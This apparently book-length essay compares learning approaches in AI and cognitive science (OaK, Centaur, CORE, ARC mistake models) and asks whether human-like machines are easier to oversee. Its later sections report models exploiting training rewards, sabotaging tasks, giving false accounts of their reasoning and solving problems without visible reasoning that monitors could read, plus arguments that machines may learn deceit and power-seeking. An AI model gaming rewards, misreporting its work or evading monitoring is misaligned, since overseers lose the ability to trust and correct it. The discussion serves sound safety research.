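OaK has little evidence behind it so far. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton admitted he could not show large-scale examples, mainly because reliable continual learning does not exist yet. In July he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they aim to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as a brain does. Sutton called current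 deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

### Human text as a starting point

Patel's main reply was that imitation and experience can work together. Human text gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from them. For example, if R1-Zero had not started out getting 15.6 per cent of answers right, it would have had very little to learn from.

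Sutton accepted that this could work in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. His best example is Go, where the program that started without human games became the stronger one. But Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, because even two players who move at random produce a winner, so a program can learn something from every game. A program that typed at random would almost never produce a proof, so it would have little to learn from. To do without human text, Sutton needs an agent that can find its own easier problems to start with, as OaK is supposed to do.

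They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate the one before. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

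If that is right, language models started with the wrong abilities. However, they have become very good at mathematics without first acquiring a squirrel's skills, so a builder evidently doesn't have to follow evolution's order. The 2026 proofs are not evidence either way on whether a machine can get from mathematics to a squirrel's ability to learn in the wild.

### The new associationism

The success of trained networks has also revived an old theory about people. Associationists held that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations, and that the same process works for every subject. Their standard example is a dog that hears a bell before each meal. On an influential account by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, each meal corrects the dog's expectation by a fraction of its error:

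change = rate × (what happened − what the dog expected)

If food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the dog's expectation of food when it hears the bell rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. Neural networks also learn by making many small corrections like these, spread across all their weights.

From the 1960s, many researchers thought learning by small corrections was far too weak to explain language or reasoning. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that deep learning has refuted this objection, since machines that learn this way now hold conversations and solve olympiad problems. He adds that the same mechanism works for very different subjects once engineers find a way to turn each into a prediction with a known answer. In text, the answer is the next word; in image generation, it is the noise that a program added to a picture; in a game, it can be the system's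 own later judgement of how well the game is going.

Sutton had told Patel that supervised learning, in which a learner gets the correct answer for each example, doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, but thinks experience can supply the labels. The brain may predict what it is about to see or hear, then check that prediction against what happens next. Rothschild points out that the dopamine signals Sutton's own theory helped to explain seem to work similarly.

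Rothschild qualifies this claim. Training by small corrections can produce a system that reasons, and its reasoning need not be a chain of associations. The networks also have structures that no associationist imagined, such as the transformer's way of relating each word to the others. And a shared learning mechanism is compatible with inborn expectations about objects, numbers or other people, like those Lake and colleagues list.

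The argument is strong against the claim that associative learning could not produce human abilities. It is much weaker evidence that people acquire their abilities this way, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the amount of language DeepSeek was trained on. Rothschild treats this as a question for psychology and neuroscience, and claims only that if today's AI is a useful model of human learning, it supports the associationists' account of the basic mechanism.

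## Centaur and other tests of how closely trained models resemble people

Rothschild leaves it to psychologists to find out whether trained networks are good models of people. One test is how well a network predicts what people do in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to make such predictions. They took on hard AI's traditional job by trying to move towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell had called for. But they relied on general-purpose learning, whereas ACT-R's designers start by proposing how memory and choice work.

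### How Centaur learned to predict people

Binz and colleagues compiled Psych-101, a collection of results from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then records which one the person chose each time and how much it paid.

Centaur's developers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had released for others to modify. According to The New York Times (2025), Llama's humanlike generality made them wonder whether they could train it to behave like a human mind. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small correction to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input by a table of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, or 64 million in all, the correction is the product of two tables, 8,000 by 8 and 8 by 8,000, which together contain 128,000 numbers. Across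 the whole model, the corrections came to 0.15 per cent of the original number of weights. Training reduced the usual loss, −ln p, but counted only the words that recorded a person's choice. It took about five days on one graphics card.

The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a set of 14 specialised models, mostly from psychology, each designed for particular kinds of experiment. This means Centaur typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 for Llama and 57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. However, psychologists usually adjust such models to each person, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out, and here each model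 had to use the same settings for everyone.

Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data (lower losses are better):

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar treasure hunt, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

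The logic questions are the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101. The slot machine task is only partly new, because Psych-101 had no experiments with three machines but did have some with more.

Centaur can also help psychologists find a theory that people can read. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Binz and colleagues asked a version of DeepSeek's R1 to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, far worse than Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product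 with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the misfit fell to 71.7. Centaur doesn't need to think like a person for this purpose, because it only has to show which choices are predictable.

### Memory limits, simulated players and shortcuts

A good imitation of people should share their limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. The memory result is serious because a small short-term memory affects how people do almost everything, and nothing in Llama's design makes it forget what it has just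 read. The reaction time is weaker evidence because Centaur produces text, so its reaction time is only a number it writes. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that behaved like a person in such tests might teach psychologists nothing, because predicting behavior doesn't explain it.

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could both predict a participant's choices and act like a participant itself. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, but these rates swap after 50 choices. The person notices and switches machines for good a few choices later. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will get that one switch wrong and nearly everything else right, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

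When Centaur played this game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. It had predicted the choices of another player, a simple simulated learner, better than Llama did. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, and the rule later changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

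Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with better results. In another game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a convincing imitation would have passed both tests.

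Other critics suspected a shortcut. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. Researchers at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four experiments on which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways:

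- With no instructions, it still beat the specialised models on all four.
- With an order always to choose J in place of the instructions, it again beat them on all four.
- With nothing left but the list of choices, it beat them on two.

Researchers concluded that Centaur does not really understand task instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last choice.

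The order to choose J is a poor test of this. Centaur's job is to predict a person, and the transcript showed a person who was plainly not choosing J every time, so a psychologist would have ignored the order too. Centaur also did significantly better with the real instructions than with any of the altered inputs, so it made some use of the instructions. The test with the bare list of choices is more informative, mainly about the specialised models. If Centaur can beat them on two experiments with only that list, beating them is weak evidence that it has captured how people think.

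A later test by Binz's team bears on the suspicion of a shortcut. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a data set 3.5 times larger. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur was consistently closer to people than before its extra training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, so it had learned something that carried over to new tasks. This does not answer the objection about the 256 digits.

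*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. It specifies no mechanisms, and the same training could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced them, whereas ACT-R's fixed mechanisms rule some behaviour out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise criticises the step from matching behaviour to matching mechanisms. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to defend the same step in 1958, but they could point to the mechanisms they were proposing. Centaur's makers would first have to find out what its mechanisms are. For now, Centaur achieves only half of what hard AI aims for, because it predicts what people choose but nobody knows whether it does so the way they do.

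### Averages and individuals

A model can match people's average answers and still make individual answers far too similar. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, describe how this distorts simulated experiments. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the averages differ by 1 point and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5, a moderate effect. If a model reproduces both averages but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4, d is 2.5, so the effect looks five times as large.

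Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron to match both the average and the spread of people's answers. Across 25 effects from experiments outside its training data, its estimates of the effect size d were off by 0.22 on average, while those of leading general models were off by between 1.25 and 3.90. Its advantage was smaller at predicting individuals, where it was 50 per cent accurate and the general models were 39 to 42 per cent accurate.

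Describing a person to a language model hardly improves its predictions. When Binz and colleagues (2026) gave models details such as a participant's age, nationality and education, the predictions changed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Centaur did reproduce some of the variety between people in the treasure hunt. Its simulated players, like the human ones, included some who repeated whatever choice had just been rewarded, some who worked out which choice led where, and some who mixed the two.

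### A small cognitive core

Two of Centaur's creators have since tried almost the opposite approach. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from a few established ideas in psychology. It has 452,608 weights, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. CORE turns the transcript of an experiment into speech sounds and passes them through six layers of memory, each working on the output of the one below. What a layer stores, retrieves and forgets depends on what it is reading at the time. It also stores only what it failed to predict. For a memory that holds a single number, the rule is:

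new memory = α × old memory + β × (x − α × old memory)

Here x is what happened, α is the fraction of the old memory that survives, and β is the learning rate. Suppose a slot machine pays 10 every time, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The memory goes from 0 to 5, then 7.25, then 8.26. If α is 1, nothing fades, and this is Rescorla and Wagner's rule for the dog and the bell. But CORE recalculates α and β for every sound it reads, so it can keep information during a game and drop it when the next game begins. Binz and Schulz found that it does this, and in the part of the model where the effect was strongest, memories faded five times as fast at the boundary between two games.

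CORE was trained on 7 million choices from 137 experiments, which took about a day on one graphics card. In sessions it had not seen, it typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the button a person pressed. Centaur gave 52 per cent, and CORE beat it in 47 of 62 studies, but Centaur had trained on only some of these data. A better comparison is with a small transformer that had the same number of layers and learned from the same sessions. It gave 58 per cent, and CORE beat it in all 62 studies. The transformer read pieces of words while CORE read speech sounds, but CORE kept most of its lead when it also read pieces of words.

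Binz and Schulz also had CORE take part in the experiments itself, as Namazova and colleagues had wanted for Centaur. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects that psychologists had reported in people. These included all 11 exploration effects but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement, probably because CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. It also did not reproduce some signs of planning, for which it has no mechanism. A version with one layer instead of six reproduced only 22 effects, and a version without forgetting reproduced 42.

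This is one of the best results for hard AI's account of people, but training still determines how CORE selects what to store and forget. Binz and Schulz describe the model as a step between classical cognitive models and black boxes. Its memory also borrows from designs that engineers developed for language models, so the credit doesn't belong to psychology alone. And CORE can only predict which button someone will press. It is a promising theory of behaviour in the laboratory, but it gives an engineer little help in building a machine that can do what people do outside it.

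### Programs that reproduce people's mistakes

Predicting a choice does not reveal what rule the person had in mind. Newell and Simon tried to recover such rules by studying one student's transcript at a time. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, automated something similar for wrong answers to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

1. They started with a program that solved the puzzle correctly.
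2. They showed a language model this program and someone's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give that answer.
3. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it produced the wrong answer, allowing for a stray square or two in larger grids.

This worked for 49 per cent of the 7,402 wrong answers left after they removed slips and blank grids. On the half of the puzzles where they could compare the two methods, trying all of the more than 16 million possible one-line changes captured only 26 per cent.

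In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and all the others blue. The most common mistake matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About 45 per cent of the mistakes that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce were like this one, applying the right operation based on the wrong feature. The programs for mistakes were also simpler. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, they were 19 per cent shorter than the correct programs, whereas programs altered at the researchers' request but still giving the right answer were 5 per cent shorter. When a program fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones more often than the last. The researchers suggest that people settle for a rule that is good enough, perhaps after checking the examples in order and stopping early.

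They then applied the method to two language models, one at three levels of reasoning effort. People got 59.9 per cent of these puzzles right on a single attempt.

| Model | Puzzles right | Extra shortening of programs for mistakes | Mistakes based on the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
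| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

The models also oversimplified, and did so more when they reasoned less. A program that tried to tell human mistakes from machine mistakes did no better than chance, or only slightly better, for the two most accurate rows, and did better for the other two. But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.82.

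The method can show that a rule could have produced a person's mistake, but it can't show that the person used that rule. LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for the same wrong answer, and they found none for half the answers. Their programs could only replace lines, not add them, so they would tend to miss mistakes people made by overcomplicating a puzzle. Still, the method compares human and machine reasoning much more directly than a score does, and it follows Marr's advice to look at how each one fails.

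### Whether more capable systems become more like people

The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found mixed results for language models. Models trained only to predict text became better at predicting people from one generation to the next. The later training that turns them into useful assistants made them worse at it in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but their direction is the same across three families of models. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The likely reason is that people rely on rules of thumb that often mislead them, and training for correct answers removes the mistakes a model must reproduce to predict people.

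Something similar happened with vision networks. Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues had found that more accurate networks more closely resembled a monkey's visual cortex, but in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this link had reversed. As networks became still more accurate, they became worse at predicting the responses of cells in the part of the cortex that handles objects, and they relied on different features of the images. The researchers corrected much of this by also training networks to attend to the parts of a picture that people find informative. The networks then became more brain-like without losing accuracy, so high accuracy does not by itself make a network less brain-like.

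Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2025 that human judgements could make networks more capable. People had picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures. The researchers trained one network to imitate these judgements, used it to judge a much larger collection of pictures, and then trained other networks to match its judgements. Those networks became better at learning new categories from very few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images.

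This is good evidence for a modest form of hard AI. People's sense of which things are alike seems to be a useful inductive bias, and the networks had not fully learned it from pictures alone. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues copied people's judgements, not the way people make them, and added those judgements to networks that had already learned by general methods.

### What predicting the brain shows

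Similar behaviour can have different causes, and brain recordings seem to offer a way around this problem. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people playing the treasure hunt, although Centaur had never been trained on brain data. The improvement over Llama was very small for scans of people reading simple sentences.

Neuroscientists were still arguing in November 2026 about how much such predictions are worth. If every picture of an animal in an experiment has a green background, a network that detects only green will predict the responses of brain cells that detect animals. Bowers, among others, has made this kind of objection to vision networks. He would rather test a model with experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the background. Defenders of the networks reply that the critics have not produced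 a better model, and that public benchmarks let everyone compare models on the same recordings. Those are reasons to keep using the networks, but they don't answer the objection, because the green detector would still score highly on a benchmark whose animal photographs all had green backgrounds.

### The intractability proof

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody will get human-like cognition by learning from human data, because the computation would take impossibly long. Their argument is generous to the learner. It may have as many perfect examples of human behaviour as it likes, and it only has to find a program that matches people slightly more often than guessing would. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

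1. Suppose a method could always find such a program in a reasonable time.
2. Take a collection of data that either follows a short program perfectly or looks so random that no short program can predict it noticeably better than chance. Telling which is a known hard problem.
3. Give the data to the method and test the program it finds on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, there was a pattern. If it doesn't, there wasn't.
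4. The method has now solved the hard problem quickly. Nearly all experts believe that this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

Therefore, no such method exists.

The proof is about how the work grows as situations become more complex, so it is compatible with success at any fixed set of experiments, including Centaur's better-than-chance predictions of people.

In a reply also from 2024, Michael Guerzhoy disputes step 2. That step allows the data to come from any source, including one designed to be as hard as possible to learn. Human behaviour is one particular source and may be much easier to learn. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. They would also have to allow for the learner's inductive biases, which may happen to suit human behaviour well.

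Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but it does not show that learning human-like cognition is feasible. A repaired proof might be a problem for hard AI too, because a psychologist who works out a program from people's behaviour is also searching for a short program that fits the data.

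## Whether human-like thinking makes a machine easier to understand and oversee

Dix's second reason for making machines human-like, that they have to deal with people, applies even if nobody can build a complete human-like mind. Oversight is the most demanding form of this interaction. People predict one another by imagining what they would do in the same position. They correct one another by finding the mistaken step in their reasoning, and they teach values with a few examples, trusting the pupil to see the point. People might be able to do all three with a machine that thought like a person.

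Algebra tutoring programs already do something like the reverse, using rules for common human mistakes to correct students. But GPS and ACT-R models are easy to inspect mainly because people wrote their rules. Deep Blue did not think like a person, yet anyone with access to it could look up its values for rooks just as easily. A fair test of whether human-like thinking helps needs machines that found their own way of thinking, which now mostly means language models.

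### Reading a model's reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer seemed highly monitorable. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from AI companies and independent groups, argued that this visible reasoning should be informative because models need it for hard problems and often write it out even when they don't need it.

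A transformer's design forces it to write down intermediate results when a problem takes many steps in a row. It chooses each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a lower one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each step of a problem takes five. It can do 20 steps in a row without writing anything. A problem with 200 steps, each depending on the one before, takes 1,000 layers, or ten passes through the stack, so the model has to write at least nine tokens along the way.

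This guarantees that some of the work passes through the text, but not that anyone can understand it, since a model could give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expected models to use words in the ordinary way by default, because the models had learned language from people. Human-like language therefore helps, though the model's reasoning steps need not be human-like.

Reading models' written reasoning has been useful in practice. Models that exploited a flaw in their training rewards or sabotaged a task often wrote beforehand that they would, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The research paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer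 could therefore get the same ability with better oversight by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, though this would take more computing power.

Korbak and colleagues' argument is about text that a model needs in order to reach its answer. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 doesn't contradict it, because Claude gave that account after it had the answer, and the sum was short enough to do without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues accepted that even the text a model needs is incomplete, so harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

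They also called the opportunity fragile. Rewarding only right answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages showed. Grading the reasoning can be worse, because the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of the reasoning it uses to solve the problem. Training a model to reason in a more natural or polite style, in the hope that seeming human will make it easier to understand, could therefore make its reasoning more pleasant to read but less accurate as a record of how it solved the problem.

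### Hard problems without written steps

Evidence from early 2026 was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March, tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't shape it to give a false impression either, but following a harmless instruction is only an indirect test of that ability.

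In September the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that GPT-6 Astra seemed able to solve "hard competition math problems entirely in its head", and called this extremely concerning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that both men had signed the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, who was by then at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability, because monitoring visible reasoning "has no good substitute now".

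In tests published in December, UK AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested before it had solved only problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

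Because of the transformer's design, a model would still have to write down some of its reasoning on a longer problem, but this now offers less protection. If a harmful plan takes a person half an hour to work out, a model that needed visible reasoning for it a year ago may not need it today. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

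A study by OpenAI suggests why. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how each stage of development affects what a model can do without visible reasoning. One of the main influences was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model with an average loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, which means its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability, such as looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before writing a token. In the example above, four loops would let the model do 80 steps instead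 of 20. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra works this way.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. In March, OpenAI had found the opposite in one small open model, whose control score fell more than tenfold during such training, so the effect probably depends on the model and the kind of training. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect visible reasoning to become less informative as models become more intelligent.

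The link with perplexity counts against the idea that a machine is easier to understand if it thinks like a person. Perplexity measures how closely a model imitates human writing, so the better the imitation, the less of its thinking the model has to show. Much the same happens in people as they gain skill. A child who counts aloud shows every step, but an adult who recalls the sum has none to report, and an expert who recognises a familiar problem has few. A machine that thought exactly like an expert might therefore be very hard to understand.

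Developers may be able to preserve readable reasoning on purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which monitoring can fail: the reasoning leaves out necessary information, the information is there but nobody can understand it, or the reasoning is clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. The paper reports that training models directly for monitorability improved it in several settings, including in models where it had already declined. It is not yet known how well the gains survive further training. This gap matters because OpenAI avoids putting direct training pressure on visible reasoning for fear of making it misleading. If the method holds up, engineers could design and test for readable reasoning whether or not the machine resembles a person.

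### Similarity and human values

The case for human-like thinking is stronger for teaching a machine what people value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that steals some candy and gets a mild penalty. The robot should learn from this to avoid other actions its owner would consider harmful, without having to try each one. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

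Suppose a learner knows that people give stealing candy a score of 20 out of 100 and returning a lost wallet 90. It predicts the score of a new action, taking someone's bicycle, by averaging the known scores according to similarity:

- If it gives stealing candy a weight of 0.8 and returning a wallet 0.2, as a person might, it predicts 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34, and leaves the bicycle alone.
- If it gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because bicycles and wallets are both things people own, it predicts 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 90 = 69, and takes the bicycle.

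Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers then obtained similarity ratings for the same actions from a range of language models, and measured how well each model's ratings correlated with people's. They did not train the language models themselves. They gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program, which could not change them, and ran it in two phases:

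1. For 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25. It received the action's morality score, with a little random noise, and updated its predictions.
2. It then chose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried, without any further learning.

They repeated this 100 times for each language model, counting every choice with a score below 50 as a bad action. Programs whose similarities were closer to people's earned higher scores and took fewer bad actions in both phases. The result also held for most of the ten values, including fairness and honesty. The exception was difficulty. Human-like similarities did not significantly help the program judge how difficult new actions were, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

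A mathematical analysis explains which similarities matter most. In a simplified case with two known actions, the predicted score of a new one is:

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the two known actions (0 is neutral), c is the new action's similarity to each of them, and d is their similarity to each other. If the scores are −2 and −1, c is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the prediction is −1.2. Underestimating c by 0.3 changes the prediction to −0.6, which makes the action look only half as bad. Underestimating d by 0.3 changes it to −1.5, an error half as large. So the learner mostly needs to judge the similarity between new and known actions as people do, and the tests with language models supported this.

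Two further checks make the result more convincing. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, Wynn and colleagues scrambled the similarities by different amounts. The learners did worse as the scrambling increased, and beyond a certain point they would have done better to ignore similarity altogether. The researchers also replaced morality with a meaningless goal, the number of characters in each description, and people's similarity judgments were no longer the best choice. Those judgments had helped with morality because the values being learned were human.

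The experiment provides less evidence about learning from a handful of examples, because with 1,000 turns and 25 actions, the program tried each action 40 times on average. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all the actions came from a single category, justice. The program's only task was to earn the scores people had given. A real machine might predict perfectly what people approve of and still pursue something else, as a con artist does. Making a machine act on human values therefore requires something beyond the human-like similarities that make those values easier to learn.

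### Bostrom on loose copies of the brain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that partial likeness to people could be the most dangerous kind. He compared three routes to a very capable machine: a faithful copy of a particular brain, a design that engineers understand from first principles, and a machine built from ideas borrowed loosely from the brain. The faithful copy should inherit the motives of the person copied, which other people have had years to get to know. Engineers could give the machine they designed from first principles goals they chose and could check. The loose copy might offer neither advantage, because its builders could combine enough borrowed parts to make it work without understanding why it worked, and without including whatever makes people care about one another.

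Bostrom therefore also worried about research on faithful copies of the brain, because it might produce loose imitations first. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a harmless example of builders misjudging why their machine works. Its brain-inspired modules turned out to contribute little to its success.

The best answer to Bostrom is that neither of his safer options exists. The Human Brain Project never came close to a faithful copy of the brain. Engineers trained today's leading models rather than designing them from first principles, and are still trying to find out how they work. If the alternative to a brain-like machine is another machine that nobody understands, his ranking gives little reason to prefer one to the other. It is still a reason not to assume that a machine is safer because some of its parts resemble those of the brain.

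### Byrnes on inborn drives

Steven Byrnes makes a more specific version of this argument. If he is right that inborn rewards steer a general-purpose learner in the cortex, a machine that copied only the learner would have people's ability to understand and plan, but not their desires. Its builders would have to supply its drives, and a carelessly chosen drive could leave a very capable machine with no concern for anyone. Byrnes points out that some people have normal intelligence and almost no compassion, so intelligence does not guarantee compassion even in human brains.

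A machine that thinks like a person would not be easy to understand. Its knowledge would be a vast network of unlabeled patterns that it had formed itself, and an engineer who wanted it to value human welfare would first have to find which patterns represented human welfare.

One reply is that builders should copy the drives as well, and Byrnes takes this possibility seriously. If researchers worked out how the brain produces compassion and the desire for approval, builders could include those drives and perhaps leave out envy and the urge to dominate. This form of hard AI is attractive because it copies the part of people that matters most for safety. However, nobody has a full list of human drives, let alone of the circuits behind them, and removing one drive might change how the others work.

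Another reply is that language models have picked up a good deal of ordinary human morality from text, though nobody gave them inborn drives. This is somewhat reassuring if future machines also start from human writing, but not if they start from their own experience, as Sutton wants. A design like OaK, with nothing specific to the world built in, would have no reason to care about people unless someone put that reason into its reward.

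### Deceit and the pursuit of power

A complete copy of human motives would bring its own dangers. People lie, flatter and compete for power, and many who behaved well have behaved badly once they gained more of it. A language model also learns from a huge amount of writing about such people. Even a faithful copy of a kind and honest person might change after years of working much faster than everyone around it.

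A defender of hard AI can answer that human vices are at least familiar. Societies have dealt with liars and would-be tyrants for thousands of years, and have developed audits, courts and elections to restrain them. Nobody had comparable experience with KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. But those restraints work partly because people are roughly equal in ability and can't copy themselves. They might work much less well on a machine, even one with human motives.

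A machine that doesn't think like a person could also be dangerous. Lying and gaining control of resources are useful for many goals, so a machine could discover both through trial and error, without learning from people.
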